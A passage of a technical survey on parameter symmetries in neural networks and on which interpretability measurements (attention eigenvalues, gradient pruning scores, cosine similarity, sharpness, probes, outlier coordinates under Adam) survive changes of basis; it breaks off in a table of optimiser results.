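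A change of residual basis R affects the two attention products differently. The output–value product maps one residual-stream vector to another, so it becomes R W_O W_V R⁻¹. The query–key product is a bilinear form, meaning that it takes two vectors and returns a number, so it becomes R⁻ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K R⁻¹. For example, suppose each product is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and R multiplies the first coordinate by 10.

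- As an output–value product, the matrix now has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). Both eigenvalues are still 1, but its singular values, the factors by which it stretches perpendicular directions, go from 1.62 and 0.62 to about 10.1 and 0.1.
- As a query–key product, it has rows (0.01, 0.1) and (0, 1), so even its eigenvalues have changed, from 1 and 1 to 0.01 and 1.

If R is a rotation, R⁻ᵀ equals R, and both products keep their eigenvalues and singular values.

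Under all of GL(d), the query–key product of a single head usually keeps only its rank. When the head is narrow, the 2·d_h rows of W_Q and W_K are normally linearly independent, and some R turns them into any other set of 2·d_h independent rows. The symmetric part of the product always keeps its numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, but both equal d_h whenever the rows are independent, so these numbers can distinguish only heads whose query and key rows overlap. More information about relations between heads survives, because all heads share the same R. In a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers also chose to limit rank when they trained a layer of many simple heads to imitate an existing attention layer.

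The table assumes no RoPE and gains of 1. The last column applies only to models without normalisation.

| Quantity | Changes A and B inside heads | Rotation of the residual stream | Any invertible R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner products between queries | changes | survives | survives |
| Entries of W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V | survive | change | change |
| Eigenvalues of W_O W_V | survive | survive | survive |
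| Singular values of W_O W_V | survive | survive | change |
| Eigenvalues and singular values of W_Qᵀ W_K | survive | survive | change |
| Rank of either product | survives | survives | survives |
| Gram matrix of token vectors | survives | survives | changes |
| Attention patterns on a given text | survive | survive | survive |
| Products expanded to pairs of tokens | survive | survive | survive |

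Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues to detect copying. A positive eigenvalue of W_U W_O W_V W_E means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copy substantially, which agrees with what they saw in the matrix entries. They caution that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower a token's score when that token is the input. An invariant quantity can therefore be a poor measure of the behaviour it is used to detect.

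A correction to the same paper illustrates the difference between eigenvalues and singular values. The intended measure of how much one head's output feeds into a later head's keys was the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V, where the first two matrices come from the later head and the last two from the earlier one. This norm does not depend on the basis used inside either head. To save time, the software moved matrices from one end of the product to the other, which preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but not the singular values or the norm. One of the two versions it may have computed was W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ. Under a change of basis in the later head, this becomes A⁻ᵀ(W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ)Aᵀ, whose norm depends on A. The norm of the other version depends in the same way on the basis of the earlier head's values. The corrected figure still shows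 the main connection, from a head that attends to the previous token, but it also shows that two of the later heads rely on another head.

### Bento's ρ

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, tries to predict what heads do from invariants, without running the model. The paper, an extended abstract for a NeurIPS workshop, compares the scoring matrix G(Δ) of a RoPE head with its value at distance zero. The difference P(Δ) = G(Δ) − G(0) is the part of the score that depends on distance, and

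ρ = (1/|D|) Σ_{Δ ∈ D} ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm and D contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length, the longest text the model handles. The distances grow by doubling because RoPE's rates are spaced geometrically too, so the sample covers fast and slow pairs alike. If ρ is zero, the head's scores do not depend on distance at any of the sampled distances, whatever the input. A high ρ means only that the weights would let distance matter. Bento calls this capacity, as opposed to use, since a head with high ρ may ignore position on a given text.

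The changes that RoPE allows inside a head leave every G(Δ) unchanged, so they also leave ρ unchanged. Multiplying W_Q alone by a constant leaves ρ unchanged too, but it is not a symmetry of the model because it makes attention sharper or flatter.

Bento tests ρ on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. Bento scores every head by how strongly it does this on repeated random sequences, then computes the rank correlation between the scores and ρ.

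| Model | Parameters | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads lie within |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The sign is expected from the mechanism, because an induction head attends to matching content at any distance, while an earlier head supplies information about the preceding token. Bento concludes that low ρ is necessary for induction but not sufficient. Low ρ is still a coarse way to find induction heads, since the lowest 30 percent of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads contains about 300 heads.

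A second experiment uses ρ to choose heads for YaRN, a method that changes RoPE's rotations so that a model can handle longer texts. Bento applied a fourfold extension to Mistral-7B, either in all heads or only in the half with the highest ρ, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The targeted version did better than full YaRN but worse than the unmodified model. On 512-token texts, the unmodified model scored 7.63, full YaRN 19.37 and the targeted version 12.92. At 4,096 tokens, they scored 5.44, 162.96 and 130.34. Changing fewer heads might reduce the damage regardless of which heads are chosen, and Bento reports no run with a random half, so the experiment doesn't show that ρ identifies the right heads.

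Bento calls the YaRN result a preliminary proof of concept and notes that the tests stay within the context length Mistral was trained for. The induction results cover four models without attention biases, none above 7 billion parameters. The method applies only to the query–key side of RoPE models.

Bento also concedes that ρ is sensitive to the softmax shift. A part of G(0) that adds the same amount to all of a query's scores doesn't affect the attention pattern, but it can raise ‖G(0)‖ and so lower ρ. Bento expects weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, to keep such parts small. This may make ρ more reliable for trained models, though not invariant.

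In the models tested, though, no change to W_Q and W_K can produce the shift exactly for all inputs. If the same token appears at many distances Δ from a query, any such change alters its scores by a sum of waves in Δ, one for each pair of coordinates that RoPE rotates. The waves have different, nonzero rates, so their sum can't equal the same nonzero amount at every distance in a long text. An approximate shift is possible because some pairs rotate slowly. In a head of width 64 with RoPE's usual base, the slowest pair turns by only about 0.27 radians over 2,048 tokens. If all token vectors share a component, a change to W_K can add a constant to every key in that pair, which raises all of a query's scores by nearly the same amount.

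The learned gains of the normalisation layers are a more serious problem, and Bento does not mention them. All four models use RMSNorm. Moving its gains into the columns of W_Q, W_K and W_V leaves the function unchanged, but it multiplies entry (i, j) of G(Δ) by the gains of coordinates i and j. This changes the norms in ρ, and usually their ratio too.

Suppose a head has two RoPE pairs and the stream has width 2. The fast pair's queries and keys read only the first coordinate, the slow pair's read only the second, and all these weights are 1. G(0) then has diagonal entries 1 and 1. At a distance Δ where the fast pair has made half a turn and the slow pair has barely moved, P(Δ) has diagonal entries −2 and approximately 0, so this distance contributes 4/2 = 2 to the sum in ρ. If the gains are 1 and 3, folding them into the weights changes the diagonal of G(0) to 1 and 9 but leaves that of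 P(Δ) at −2 and approximately 0. The contribution falls to 4/82, or about 0.05, even though the head's scores don't change.

We can solve this problem by always moving the gains into the weights first. The residual stream's remaining rotations then do not affect the Frobenius norm, so ρ is invariant under them as well as under the changes inside the head. This convention also makes the norms easier to interpret. If the normalised vectors pointed equally often in all directions, ‖G(0)‖² would be the average squared score at distance zero, and ‖P(Δ)‖² the average squared change in the score at distance Δ. We don't know whether the convention would strengthen or weaken the correlations with induction. The gains should also be moved before computing the eigenvalues of W_O W_V, because moving them changes W_V but not W_O.

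### Arbitrary changes of coordinates

The groups considered so far contain only linear changes that a network of the same architecture can absorb. *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* (Wentworth, 2022), an online post, examines what remains if each layer's state can be described in any coordinates, including curved ones, as long as the change of coordinates is smooth and invertible. If f₁ computes a state and f₂ takes it as input, a change of coordinates g replaces f₁ with g∘f₁ and f₂ with f₂∘g⁻¹, so the composition f₂∘f₁ stays the same.

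Near any one point, a smooth layer is approximately linear, and its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, describes it. Changing the coordinates before and after the layer multiplies the Jacobian on both sides by invertible matrices, which can turn it into any other matrix of the same shape and rank. Wentworth concludes that rank is the only local structure to survive. It can still be informative. For example, a layer that maps 512 numbers to 512 numbers may depend on them only through a summary of 22 numbers, and its Jacobian then has rank at most 22 in every coordinate system. (For several layers in a row, the ranks of the products of their Jacobians survive too.)

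Wentworth finds one further kind of structure across the whole input space, in the groups of inputs that share an output. His first example uses functions from the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} to itself. One function sends three of the values to one output and two to another, while a second splits them four and one. Both have two possible outputs, but no relabelling of inputs and outputs turns one into the other. For smooth functions, the sizes of these groups are no longer meaningful because a change of coordinates can stretch them, but the topology of each group stays the same. If the inputs that give some output form a circle, they form a closed loop in any coordinates.

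Wentworth guesses that low-dimensional summaries would provide a bit less than half of interpretability, and topology only a small further part. The main thing missing from his list is sparsity, the property that each quantity depends on only a few others. If we can choose coordinates freely, any layer can look sparse, so finding sparsity provides no information about the network. For example, if a layer multiplies its input x by an invertible matrix W, we can describe the input by Wx instead, and the layer becomes the identity, in which each output depends on exactly one input.

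The conclusion is much weaker for the symmetries of real architectures. Reordering and rescaling ReLU units never turns a zero weight into a nonzero one. Rotating the residual stream changes which entries of W_in are zero, but not which virtual weights between hidden units in different layers are zero. So it can be meaningful to say that a unit receives input from only a few earlier units, but not that it reads only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

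Wentworth too concludes that the allowed changes need restricting, and considers three sources of restrictions:

- The data have structure of their own, such as which pixels of an image are next to each other, and arbitrary changes of coordinates would destroy it. He would rather not rely on this, because it brings in the researcher's knowledge of the data instead of the network's.
- Coordinates that make a network sparse may depend delicately on the exact weights, so that a small change in the weights, with hardly any effect on behaviour, calls for completely different coordinates. Allowing only changes of coordinates that are less sensitive would exclude these. Wentworth considered this the most promising direction.
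- Gradient descent may favour some coordinates, but he thought the right response would be to study the whole training process in a coordinate-free way, and expected the result to be mostly the same as restricting sensitivity.

One commenter suggested a fourth restriction, allowing only changes that leave something that can still be written as a neural network. For relu networks with typical weights, this again leaves only reordering and rescaling. Another commenter proposed using the matrix of inner products between the activations of a layer's units over many inputs. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gram matrix. Wentworth replied that these eigenvalues would be independent of the coordinates only if no changes other than rotations were allowed.

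## Measurements that change although the function does not

### An audit for gradient scores

Software that shrinks trained networks often ranks the parts of a network by the size of their gradients and removes those with the lowest rank. Rescaling a head's query and key weights can change this ranking without affecting the output, and Kim designed an audit to find out how often this changes a decision. The audit has five steps:

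1. Rewrite the model using a parameter symmetry. For example, multiply each head's query weights by a number c and divide its key weights by c, with a different c for each head.
2. Run both versions on the same inputs. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the change was not a symmetry, and the audit stops.
3. Compute the gradient scores in both versions and compare them, for instance by counting how many of the three highest-scoring heads they have in common.
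4. Remove heads according to each set of scores, and compare the accuracy of the two pruned models.
5. Repeat the comparison with a score that should be the same in both versions.

Suppose a head's score S is the combined length of the gradients for its query and key weights. Let a be the squared length of the key gradient before rescaling, and b that of the query gradient. Rescaling multiplies the key gradient by c, because changing an entry of W_K/c by a small amount ε has the same effect as changing the original entry by cε, and it divides the query gradient by c. Adding the squares gives

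S(c)² = ac² + b/c².

For example, if head 1 has a = b = 1 and head 2 has a = b = 4, then at c = 1 their S² values are 2 and 8, so head 2 seems more important. Rescaling head 1 by c = 3 raises its S² to 9 + 1/9, or about 9.1, which puts it ahead of head 2. Any c above about 2.81 would reverse the ranking without changing the network's predictions.

The two terms of S² always multiply to ab, so their sum has a minimum of 2√(ab), reached when they are equal, and no upper limit. Kim uses this to prove that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as we can rescale each head separately and none of the gradients is zero. Kim picks a target score for each head, in the desired order and above every head's minimum, then solves for the c that reaches each target. Kim tried this on one layer of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentences by sentiment. Scales between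 0.159 and 4.53 reversed the order of all 12 heads, while the outputs changed by less than 0.00001.

### How much the decisions change

In 66 audits of single 12-head attention layers in text classifiers, the three highest-scoring heads in one version of the layer had a median of one head in common with the three highest-scoring heads in the other. Two sets of three heads drawn at random would also have a median of one in common, so in the median audit the two rankings agreed no better than chance on the top three.

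The largest effect on accuracy was in a sentiment classifier based on the language model ELECTRA. Kim ranked all 144 heads together and removed the lowest 22. The rankings from the original and rescaled weights agreed on 18 of these. Pruning with the original ranking reduced accuracy from 95.18 to 50.92 percent, about what guessing would give, because it removed every head in the last layer. The rescaled ranking kept two of those heads, and accuracy was 94.84 percent. So we can't assume that the weights as published give the right scores.

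These experiments used deliberately extreme scales, from 0.125 to 10. In eight public checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights), Kim calculated the c that would give the two matrices in each query–key or value–output pair equal norms, and found values between 0.837 and 1.077. Rescaling by c changes S by at most a factor of c or 1/c, whichever is larger, because each term of S² changes by c² or 1/c². Balancing these checkpoints would therefore change any head's score by at most about 20 percent, and two heads could swap order only if their scores were within a factor of 1.43 of each other.

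Kim's mildest scales run from 0.5 to 2. In DistilBERT, they reduced the average overlap of the top three heads to 0.79, while the most extreme scales reduced it to 0.51. In pruned RoBERTa models, the mildest scales led to an accuracy gap of 17.9 percentage points on a paraphrase task but less than one point on a sentiment task. Kim argues that a decision that changes under these scales is unreliable because ordinary checkpoints already vary that much, but the measured imbalances are much smaller.

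A different experiment gives a better idea of the natural effect. Kim pruned 28 of RoBERTa's 144 heads in four rounds, once starting from the published weights and once after balancing them. Final accuracy was 89.22 percent without balancing and 88.24 percent with it, a difference of four examples out of 408.

Other software can create larger imbalances. Some methods that store a model in fewer bits first rescale its weights to make rounding easier. Kim warns that a later pruning step then uses gradients that depend on this rescaling, which has nothing to do with pruning.

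Rescaling can also change decisions that depend on an absolute threshold. Some methods for protecting the privacy of training data, for example, shorten the gradient of any example if it exceeds a fixed length. After rescaling, a median of 20.8 percent of examples crossed Kim's threshold. But rescaling hardly changed the order of the examples. In a larger set of DistilBERT audits, the average rank correlation between the orders before and after rescaling was 0.998, even under extreme scales. Setting the threshold at the median length of the new gradients would therefore probably have changed far fewer decisions.

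The raw gradient still correctly measures how the loss responds to small changes in the weights as they are stored. This matters for further training, because two versions of a head that compute the same function can change by different amounts in the next gradient step. For a small step, the query–key product changes by −η(c²U + V/c²), where η is the learning rate, and U and V are the contributions from updating the keys and queries at c = 1.

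### Scores that pass the audit

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is the same in both versions, because the loss is the same function of the input. Kim confirmed this for an image classifier, where the cosine similarity between the two versions' input gradients was at least 0.99998 for every image.

Multiplying each weight by its gradient also gives the same score after rescaling, since the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows. Another common method multiplies a head's output by a mask, a number that is normally 1, and measures the derivative of the loss with respect to the mask. Changing the mask has the same effect in the original and rescaled networks, so this score doesn't change either. Kim's negative results therefore apply to raw weight gradients, not to every pruning method that uses derivatives.

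Kim also tests several remedies. The most direct is ablation in function space, which removes one head at a time and measures how much the model's outputs change. In each of the 66 audits, the three most important heads were the same in both versions. This method requires an extra run of the model for each head.

However, some symmetries change the measured effect of setting a head's output to zero. For example, we can add a vector v to a head's value bias and subtract W_O v from the layer's output bias without changing the function. Setting the head's output to zero then removes the added W_O v but leaves the subtracted one, so the measured effect depends on v. Replacing the head's output with its average over many inputs avoids this, because the average also contains W_O v.

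Balancing, a simple form of gauge fixing, takes less work. It rescales each pair of matrices to have the same norm before the gradients are computed. All rescaled versions of a head lead to the same balanced version, so existing pruning software can stay as it is. But equal norms don't determine the basis inside a head. Stretching one inner coordinate of the queries and shrinking another can change the gradients while leaving the matrices balanced.

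The quotient score is also unaffected by these changes of basis, because it replaces the gradients of the two factors with the gradient of the loss with respect to their product. For example, the first unit of the two-unit network has weights (2, 3). If Z is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product of these weights, the derivatives with respect to the incoming and outgoing weights are 3Z and 2Z. Dividing each derivative by the other weight gives Z. After rescaling to (20, 0.3), the derivatives are 0.3Z and 20Z, and the same divisions again give Z.

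For matrices, let Z be the gradient with respect to the entries of W_Qᵀ W_K. Because the rank of this product is limited to d_h, only part of Z points in a direction in which the product can move. The quotient score is the length of that part,

‖Π_Q Z + Z Π_K − Π_Q Z Π_K‖,

where Π_Q and Π_K project onto the row spaces of W_Q and W_K. An invertible change of basis inside the head leaves Z and both row spaces the same. Kim gives a formula that needs only the ordinary gradients of W_Q and W_K and the solution of two small systems of equations.

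The theorem behind the score assumes that the loss depends on the two matrices only through their product. This assumption excludes the query–key pair of a RoPE head, but not its value–output pair. As with Bento's ρ, moving the learned gains of a normalisation layer into the weights can also change the score, so we need to choose a convention for the gains before computing it.

The quotient score applies to a whole head and can't rank the coordinates inside it. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) show why such a ranking would mean little. They fine-tune a model by adding a product BA of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix, and some compression methods delete the inner coordinates that seem least important. Suppose B and A are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Deleting the first inner coordinate removes the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which has norm 1. We can also write the same product as (BG)(G⁻¹A),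 where G has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). Deleting the first coordinate now removes the matrix with rows (1, −10) and (0, 0), which has a norm of about 10. Kim proves that, depending on the factorization, the norm of the deleted part can take any value at or above the smallest nonzero singular value of BA.

Passing the audit doesn't make a score useful, as Kim acknowledges. A score of 1 for every head would pass. In the ELECTRA example, balancing makes the selected heads the same in both versions, but removing those heads could still ruin the model's performance.

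### Cosine similarity

Researchers often compare the activation vectors u and v of two inputs by the cosine of the angle between them, uᵀv/(‖u‖‖v‖). A value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction, and researchers commonly take this to mean that the network treats the two inputs as similar.

Suppose two relu units have activations (1, 1) for one input and (1, 0) for another. The cosine between these vectors is 0.71. Multiplying the second unit's activation by 10 changes the vectors to (1, 10) and (1, 0), and the cosine drops to 0.10. Multiplying the first unit's activation by 10 instead raises the cosine to 0.995. In both cases, dividing the rescaled unit's outgoing weight by 10 keeps the outputs the same. For example, outgoing weights of (2, 1) give outputs of 3 and 2 before rescaling, and weights of (2, 0.1) give the same outputs after the first rescaling.

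*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) describes the general case. Changing every activation vector from h to Dh changes the inner product uᵀv to uᵀDᵀDv. The matrix DᵀD acts as a metric, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. It equals the identity only if D is a rotation or reflection, in which case all cosines stay the same.

Cain tested this by inserting an invertible matrix D between the last hidden layer and the classifier of small trained networks, and multiplying the classifier's weights by D⁻¹. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, all predictions stayed the same, but the cosines changed by 0.13 on average. The Jaccard index between each input's old and new sets of ten nearest neighbours (the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members in the two sets combined) averaged 0.72. Two sets of ten with this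 index share about 8.4 members, so about 16 percent of the neighbours changed, rather than the 28 percent or so that Cain infers.

The effect grew as D stretched directions more unevenly. In a small image classifier, about 37 percent of inputs had a different nearest neighbour when D's largest stretch was 20 times its smallest.

Most of these matrices are not parameter symmetries of the original networks, which is why Cain had to insert an extra matrix. For relu units, rescaling alone makes cosines unreliable. But in the residual stream of a transformer with normalisation layers, the allowed changes preserve cosines (with LayerNorm, after we subtract each vector's mean). Cain's conclusion that cosine similarity is not an intrinsic property of learned representations is therefore too broad for this case. Cain leaves large transformers to future work.

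Cain suggests either comparing subspaces or choosing standard coordinates by whitening. Whitening multiplies the activations by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over a dataset, so that they vary equally in all directions. The inner product becomes uᵀΣ⁻¹v, which does not depend on the original coordinates. But the resulting cosines depend on the dataset, and they give directions in which the activations hardly vary the same weight as those in which they vary most. In Cain's digit network, the eigenvalues of Σ ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest.

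Similarities can change even more freely in a network with spare units. Theiss and colleagues study the matrix of similarities between the activation vectors of all pairs of inputs. They add features from another network and set the outgoing weights of these features to zero, so the function doesn't change. They then duplicate and amplify them until these features dominate the matrix. This can bring the matrix's correlation with the other network's similarity matrix arbitrarily close to 1. Whitening does not remove this problem, because it treats the added features like any others.

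### Flatness of the loss

According to a long-standing hypothesis, networks work better on new data if training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling ReLU units can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function.

A single unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight c shows this. Its loss on a positive input x with target y is ½(acx − y)². When the unit fits the target exactly, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the two weights, has eigenvalues 0 and (a² + c²)x². The weights (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) both give the output 6x, but the larger eigenvalue is 13x² for the first pair and 400.09x² for the second, so by this measure the second is about 31 times as sharp.

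The eigenvalue of 0 belongs to the direction in which a grows and c shrinks while their product stays the same. It would exist no matter how well the data determined the function. If we treat the product p = ac as the variable, the loss is ½(px − y)², and its curvature is x² in both versions. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) generalises this by defining an effective Hessian that excludes the symmetry directions. It warns that when a Hessian has many near-zero eigenvalues, symmetry may cause all of them.

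Earlier studies of transformers found only a weak correlation between flatness and performance on new data. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that existing measures of sharpness fail there because attention has much richer symmetries than ordinary layers. They redefine sharpness on the quotient, the space in which all versions of a network related by these symmetries count as one point. This answers the objection that rescaling can make a minimum look sharp, but only experiments can show whether flatness in the new sense explains why networks work well on new data.

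### Testing common interpretability tools

Most interpretability tools work with activations. When a symmetry changes an activation vector h to Dh, it also multiplies every matrix applied to h by D⁻¹. We can test a tool by applying it again in the new coordinates and checking whether it leads to the same conclusion.

**Single units and coordinates.** Reordering or rescaling units does not change which inputs activate each unit most strongly. A rotation mixes the coordinates, so a reading of a single coordinate then describes a combination of the original ones.

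The same applies to patching, which copies activations from a run of the model on one input into a run on another. Suppose the activations are (2, 0) in the first run and (0, 2) in the second. Copying only the first coordinate from the second run into the first gives (0, 0). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the vectors are (√2, √2) and (−√2, √2), and copying the first coordinate gives (−√2, √2). This is (0, 2) in the original coordinates, so the same procedure now replaces the whole vector. Copying the entire vector has the same effect in any coordinates, because every later layer multiplies it by D⁻¹.

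**Steering vectors.** Adding a steering vector s to the activations pushes the model towards some behaviour. Often s is the average activation on one set of texts minus the average on another. In the new coordinates this difference is Ds, and later layers turn it back into s, so the effect is the same for any invertible D. But if the researcher first scales the vector to a fixed length, only rotations, reflections and reorderings preserve the effect, because other changes alter the length of s.

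**Linear probes.** A linear probe predicts a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a weighted sum wᵀh of the activations. The probe D⁻ᵀw makes the same predictions from Dh as w does from h, so without regularisation the best fit has the same accuracy in both cases. This assumes that the data determine the best probe's predictions. With more activations than examples, many probes may fit perfectly, and the choice among them can depend on whether the probe is trained on h or Dh.

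Regularisation often adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to keep the probe's weights w small. Suppose a single activation is always 1 or −1 and the probe should predict that number. Minimising the average squared error plus λw² with λ = 1 gives predictions of ±0.5. If we multiply the activation by 10, a much smaller weight is enough, so the penalty has less effect and the predictions become about ±0.99. Rotating the activations doesn't change the regularised predictions, because w rotates with them and keeps its length. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation first would remove the dependence on rescaling, but it would introduce a dependence on rotation, because a rotation changes the standard deviations we divide by.

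When a symmetry changes the activations from h to Dh, a probe's weights w become D⁻ᵀw and a steering vector s becomes Ds. The two rules agree if D is a rotation. But if D multiplies the first coordinate by 10, probe weights of (1, 1) become (0.1, 1), while a steering vector of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1). Using a probe's weights as a steering vector therefore has different effects in equivalent versions of the network.

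**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector h by Fa, where the columns of F are many learned feature directions and most of the coefficients in a are zero. Training minimises the error ‖h − Fa‖² plus a penalty on the coefficients, usually with the columns of F held at a fixed length. As Cain notes, the features become DF when the activations become Dh. With the same coefficients, the error is then ‖D(h − Fa)‖², which equals the old error for every h only if D preserves lengths. If D multiplies one coordinate by 10, errors in that coordinate count 100 times as much, and training may find other features. If D is a rotation, the best solution is the old one rotated, although two training runs may still end in different solutions.

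**Weight norms.** Bento and Seabra point out that weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, is invariant under rotations but not under general linear changes. This sum is 13 for the unit (2, 3) and 400.09 for (20, 0.3).

A coordinate-dependent measurement can still matter when a computer stores the weights, because rounding acts on individual numbers. Bento and Seabra compared two fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2 7B, one with learned rotations and one without. At full precision, both had a perplexity of 4.08. With weights stored in 4 bits, perplexity was 5.45 with the rotations and 13.22 without. They measured perplexity on a single stretch of 2,048 tokens, so this is a feasibility check, not a full benchmark.

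The table shows how all four kinds of change affect each tool, although a given part of a network may allow only some of them. "Same" means the conclusion does not change after we renumber or convert the coordinates. For probes and sparse autoencoders, "same" refers to the best solution.

| Tool or measurement | Permutation | Positive rescaling of coordinates | Rotation | Any invertible D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
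| Which inputs activate a single unit most | same | same | changes | changes |
| Patching a single coordinate | same | same | changes | changes |
| Patching the whole vector | same | same | same | same |
| Steering by a difference of averages | same | same | same | same |
| Steering by a vector of fixed length | same | changes | same | changes |
| Steering along a probe's weights | same | changes | same | changes |
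| Linear probe without regularisation | same | same | same | same |
| Linear probe with penalty λ‖w‖² | same | changes | same | changes |
| Sparse autoencoder | same | changes | same | changes |
| Cosine similarity | same | changes | same | changes |
| Norm of a whole weight matrix | same | changes | same | changes |
| Norm of its gradient | same | changes | same | changes |

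## When architecture or training makes particular coordinates meaningful

A preferred (or privileged) basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or training singles out. In a relu layer, the architecture fixes the axes because the layer's symmetries can reorder and rescale units but not mix them. A transformer's architecture singles out no axes in the residual stream, since we can rotate the stream and adjust the weights to compensate without changing the network's function. Training can still single out axes if it treats rotated versions of the same network differently, as it does with Adam, the most common optimiser for language models.

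### Axes fixed by the architecture

Even when the architecture fixes the axes, a single unit can represent more than one feature (property of the input). Suppose a network must represent three features with two relu units, and at most one feature is present at a time. It can use the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The next layer can tell the features apart, because relu(h₁ − h₂) is positive only for the first, relu(h₂ − h₁) only for the second and relu(h₁ + h₂ − 1) only for the third. Unit 1 responds to both the first and the third feature, and reordering or rescaling the units does not change this. Training determines how the features lie relative to the axes that the architecture fixes.

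Training may still tend to place activations along the fixed axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this on small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and reconstruct it from that vector. Bird applied tanh along a set of directions other than the usual coordinate axes, for example along 48 directions in a layer of 24 units. The other choices, such as the optimiser and the initial weights, treated all directions alike.

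The method detects clustering by rotating a cone through the plane of two chosen directions and counting the activation vectors inside it. After training, the count peaked when the cone pointed along a chosen direction, and the activations did not align with the standard axes. Bird also removed the nonlinearity just before the measured layer, so the nonlinearity's limited range could not have produced the clusters directly. The experiment is good evidence that a nonlinearity can cause activations to align with its own axes, at least in small networks.

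The evidence for one concept per axis is weaker. In some planes the cone contained up to about 90 percent of the dataset, but in many it contained almost none, so the activations may cluster around only some of the directions. Bird did find directions that respond to a single human category, but notes that clustering across a whole dataset suggests one concept per axis without proving it.

### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

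Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers have values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. This would be surprising if the axes were arbitrary, because a large feature pointing in a random direction would spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They counted values with magnitude above 6 as outliers and found them in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer.

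They also wanted a measure that did not need a threshold, and chose kurtosis. For the coordinates x₁, …, x_d of one token's vector, with mean μ, it is

κ = mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [mean of (xᵢ − μ)²]².

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a distribution with more extreme values has a higher one. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a token's vector are approximately normal, so κ should be close to 3. By contrast, if 1,279 coordinates are normal with variance 1 and the last is 20, κ is about 74. Elhage and colleagues averaged κ over many tokens and found values far above 3. A random rotation of the same vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3. (A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that there is no preferred basis, because features aligned with the axes could themselves have normally distributed values.)

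LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, since its mean subtraction and its gains depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector and so commutes with every rotation. The model performed equally well, but the outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme.

Rounding was another possibility, because computers add numbers of very different sizes less precisely. Rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss by far less than a different random initialisation would, so the model's outputs did not depend on the axes. To test rounding during training, they trained two models with fixed rotations between the residual stream and the layers:

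- In the first model, every layer used the same rotation. The kurtosis in the stream was about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed.
- In the second, every read and write had its own rotation. The kurtosis in the stream was again about 3, and the layers' own coordinates showed only slight outliers.

Both models performed about as well as the original, so transformers do not need these outliers to work well. The outliers seem to build up when all layers use the same coordinates. This left Adam as the most likely cause, although Elhage and colleagues said they had not shown this conclusively.

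### How Adam favours the stored axes

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, every weight therefore moves by about the same amount, in a direction determined by the sign of its gradient.

Suppose a hidden unit writes to a residual stream of width 2, and the gradient for its two outgoing weights is (3, 4). Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to (3, 4), whereas Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If we first rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (−0.71, 4.95) and Adam's step becomes (−1, 1), which is about (0, 1.41) in the original coordinates. The two versions of the same network therefore receive different updates, and after one step they no longer compute the same function.

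Later experiments changed the optimiser directly. In one, a transformer with 12 million parameters learned to write simple children's stories. With Adam, its excess kurtosis (κ − 3) rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, its excess kurtosis stayed near 0, but SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared more optimisers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Their method, OrthoAdam, multiplies the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step in those coordinates and rotates the step back. They also tried softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of softmax so that a head can give almost no attention to any token.

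| Optimiser | Gains in RMSNorm | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one per coordinate | softmax-1 | 230.4 | 26.6 |
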